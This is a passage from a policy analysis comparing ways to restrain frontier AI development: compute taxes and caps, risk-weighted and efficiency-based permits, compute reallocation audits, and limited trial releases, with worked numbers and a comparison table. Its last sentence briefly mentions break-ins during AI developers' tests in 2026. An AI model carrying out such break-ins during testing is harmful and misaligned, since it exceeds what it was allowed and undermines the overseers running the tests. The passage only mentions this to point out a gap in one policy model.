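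Congressional procedure makes a tax easier to pass than a cap. Faivre and Cen explain that the Senate can pass major tax bills by a simple majority, while other bills often need 60 of the 100 votes. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Democrats will have at least 56 Senate seats from January and that the shape of any AI legislation is still unclear. If Congress decided to restrain frontier AI, it might choose a tax because it had the votes for one, even if joint surprises in costs and dangers made a cap the better tool.

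### Permits weighted by risk

Christoph proposes tradable compute permits that would address safety more directly. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier, so a developer with weak safeguards would need more permits per unit of compute than one with strong safeguards. The scheme would fix the total of compute multiplied by assessed risk and let physical compute vary.

Suppose all developers start with a multiplier of 1, and evaluators adjust it in proportion to marginal damage at 60 units of compute. If better safeguards raise the value of each unit by 10 and reduce its marginal damage from 40 to 32, the multiplier falls to 0.8. The same 60 permits then cover 75 units, close to the best level of about 74. If an accident instead lowers the value of each unit by 20 and raises its marginal damage by 20, the multiplier rises to 1.5 and the permits cover only 40 units.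 The best level is 28, so the loss is 90, compared with 640 under a fixed cap on compute.

Risk weights are too strict when value and damage both rise unexpectedly, because the multiplier reflects only the extra danger. If value rises by 20 and damage by 10, the multiplier rises to 1.25 and the permits cover only 48 units, though the best level has risen to 68. The loss is 250, compared with 40 under an unweighted cap. The regulator could correct for this by selling more permits as their price rose, so that 85 permits covered 68 units.

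A regulator who fears catastrophe may accept that error, since it leaves too little activity rather than too much. If evaluators update the multiplier only after a training run has finished, the scheme works like a fixed cap for that run. Christoph also warns that developers might split their work into pieces small enough to escape the rule.

### Permits that reward efficiency

The scheme Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi propose in *AI Cap-and-Trade* has different aims. They want companies to run their models with fewer computations, to reduce emissions and help academics and small firms compete. They connect this to safety by arguing that advanced AI is more worrying if only a few companies can build it. But their permits reward efficiency, and a more efficient computation can also do more harm, as the comparison of better algorithms and cheaper chips showed.

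How such a scheme responds to surprises depends on how the government hands out permits. The paper describes two common methods. Under grandfathering, a company receives permits for a fraction of its past use, so the total stays fixed when AI becomes more valuable. Under benchmarking, a company receives permits based on its current output and an efficiency standard. A developer that just meets the standard gets every permit it needs, however much it grows. After good news of 20, such developers would expand to 120 units in the base model, as they would without any rule.

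### Moving compute away from capability research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting what companies do with their compute. Each company would log and classify all its workloads and publish the results, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. In the paper's example, a company uses 66 per cent of its compute for research that makes models more capable. Under the limit, that share falls to 20 per cent, and 51 per cent goes to serving customers.

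The scheme is an indexed cap because it fixes a share and lets the total vary. If good news about value leads a company to buy a third more chips, it can also do a third more capability research while staying at 20 per cent. A limit on the amount of research compute would prevent this.

Separating research from serving customers helps if the danger comes mainly from building more capable models. Developers can then meet unexpected demand by serving more customers with the models they already have. It helps less if a model already on sale proves unexpectedly good at hacking, because the limit doesn't cover the compute used to run it. Some safety work would also count against the 20 per cent, since Dean and Larsen include any research that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. If an unexpected discovery made such research more productive, the limit would slow that research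 down.

Dean and Larsen do not think basic logging is enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to use outside compute or mislabel research. They believe extra auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

### The proposals compared

The next table applies two surprises to simplified versions of these rules. In the joint surprise, value rises by 20 and marginal damage by 10, so the best level of activity is 68. In the opposite surprise, value rises by 20 but marginal damage falls by 10, so the best level is 84.

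| Rule | What it fixes | What it lets vary | Activity after the joint surprise | Activity after the opposite surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute tax of 40 | Charge per unit | Total compute | 80 | 80 |
| Token tax of 10 per cent | Charge as a share of the price | Total compute and the charge per unit | 114 | 114 |
| Unweighted compute cap | Total compute | Permit price | 60 | 60 |
| Christoph's weighted permits | Compute × assessed risk | Physical compute | 48 | 80 |
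| Permits by efficiency benchmark | Compute per unit of output | Output and total compute | 120 | 120 |
| Dean and Larsen's reallocation | Share used for capability research | Total compute | 72 | 72 |

The token tax row is for a case where all sales are taxable, and the benchmark row is for one where developers only just meet the standard. In the last row, activity means capability research, which starts at 60 per cent of a company's 100 units of compute, and the company's total compute grows to 120 units.

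Only the weighted permits respond to danger. The token tax and the benchmark miss by more than any other rule in both cases. This is because they were designed for other purposes and barely restrain activity even before the surprise. For those two, their strictness matters far more than whether they set a price or a quantity.

### Differing beliefs and testing before release

Guerreiro and colleagues object to taxes because developers and regulators disagree about risk, which has nothing to do with correlation. In their model, one developer has a finished algorithm and is more optimistic about its risks than the rest of society. The developer can release the algorithm to everyone at once, or test it on a limited number of users first and use the results to decide what to do next.

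One kind of tax makes developers pay for harm after it happens, as liability does. An optimistic developer expects to pay less than the regulator expects it to, and so holds back too little. If developers in the base model expected to pay for only half of the true marginal damage, they would carry out about 78 units instead of 60.

The other kind charges in advance for the harm the regulator expects. This can work if the regulator knows what each developer believes and charges optimistic developers more. But developers would then have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic, and the regulator has no way to check.

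The objection is much stronger against liability than against an advance tax on compute, because a developer owes the tax of 40 per unit whatever it believes about the danger. In the base model of Guerreiro and colleagues, developers suffer none of the harm themselves, so the correction for beliefs at the final release stage disappears. Beliefs still cause a problem at the testing stage, because optimistic developers expect too much from the results and test the algorithm on too many people. An appendix also shows that a tax with a sudden jump could reproduce the best outcome, so the failure is specific to taxes that charge the same amount for every user.

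They instead propose trial and approval, in which the regulator limits the number of users and doesn't need to know what developers believe. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as an example of a company voluntarily running a limited trial.

Testing also reduces the problem of joint surprises. If a trial reveals the extra danger before the regulator sets the limit, the regulator can allow for it. This approach is a limit on quantity that responds to measured danger. It would also help with the optimists' effect on permit markets, since developers who dismiss a risk will not save permits to prepare for a tighter cap.

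The result depends on the regulator being able to reverse the first release. If a release is permanent, as it is when anyone can download the algorithm, the regulator cannot use a trial to decide whether to withdraw it later. The best policy in the model is then to allow or forbid release based on what the regulator already expects. The model also begins with a finished algorithm, so it leaves out harm during development, such as the break-ins during OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests in 2026.
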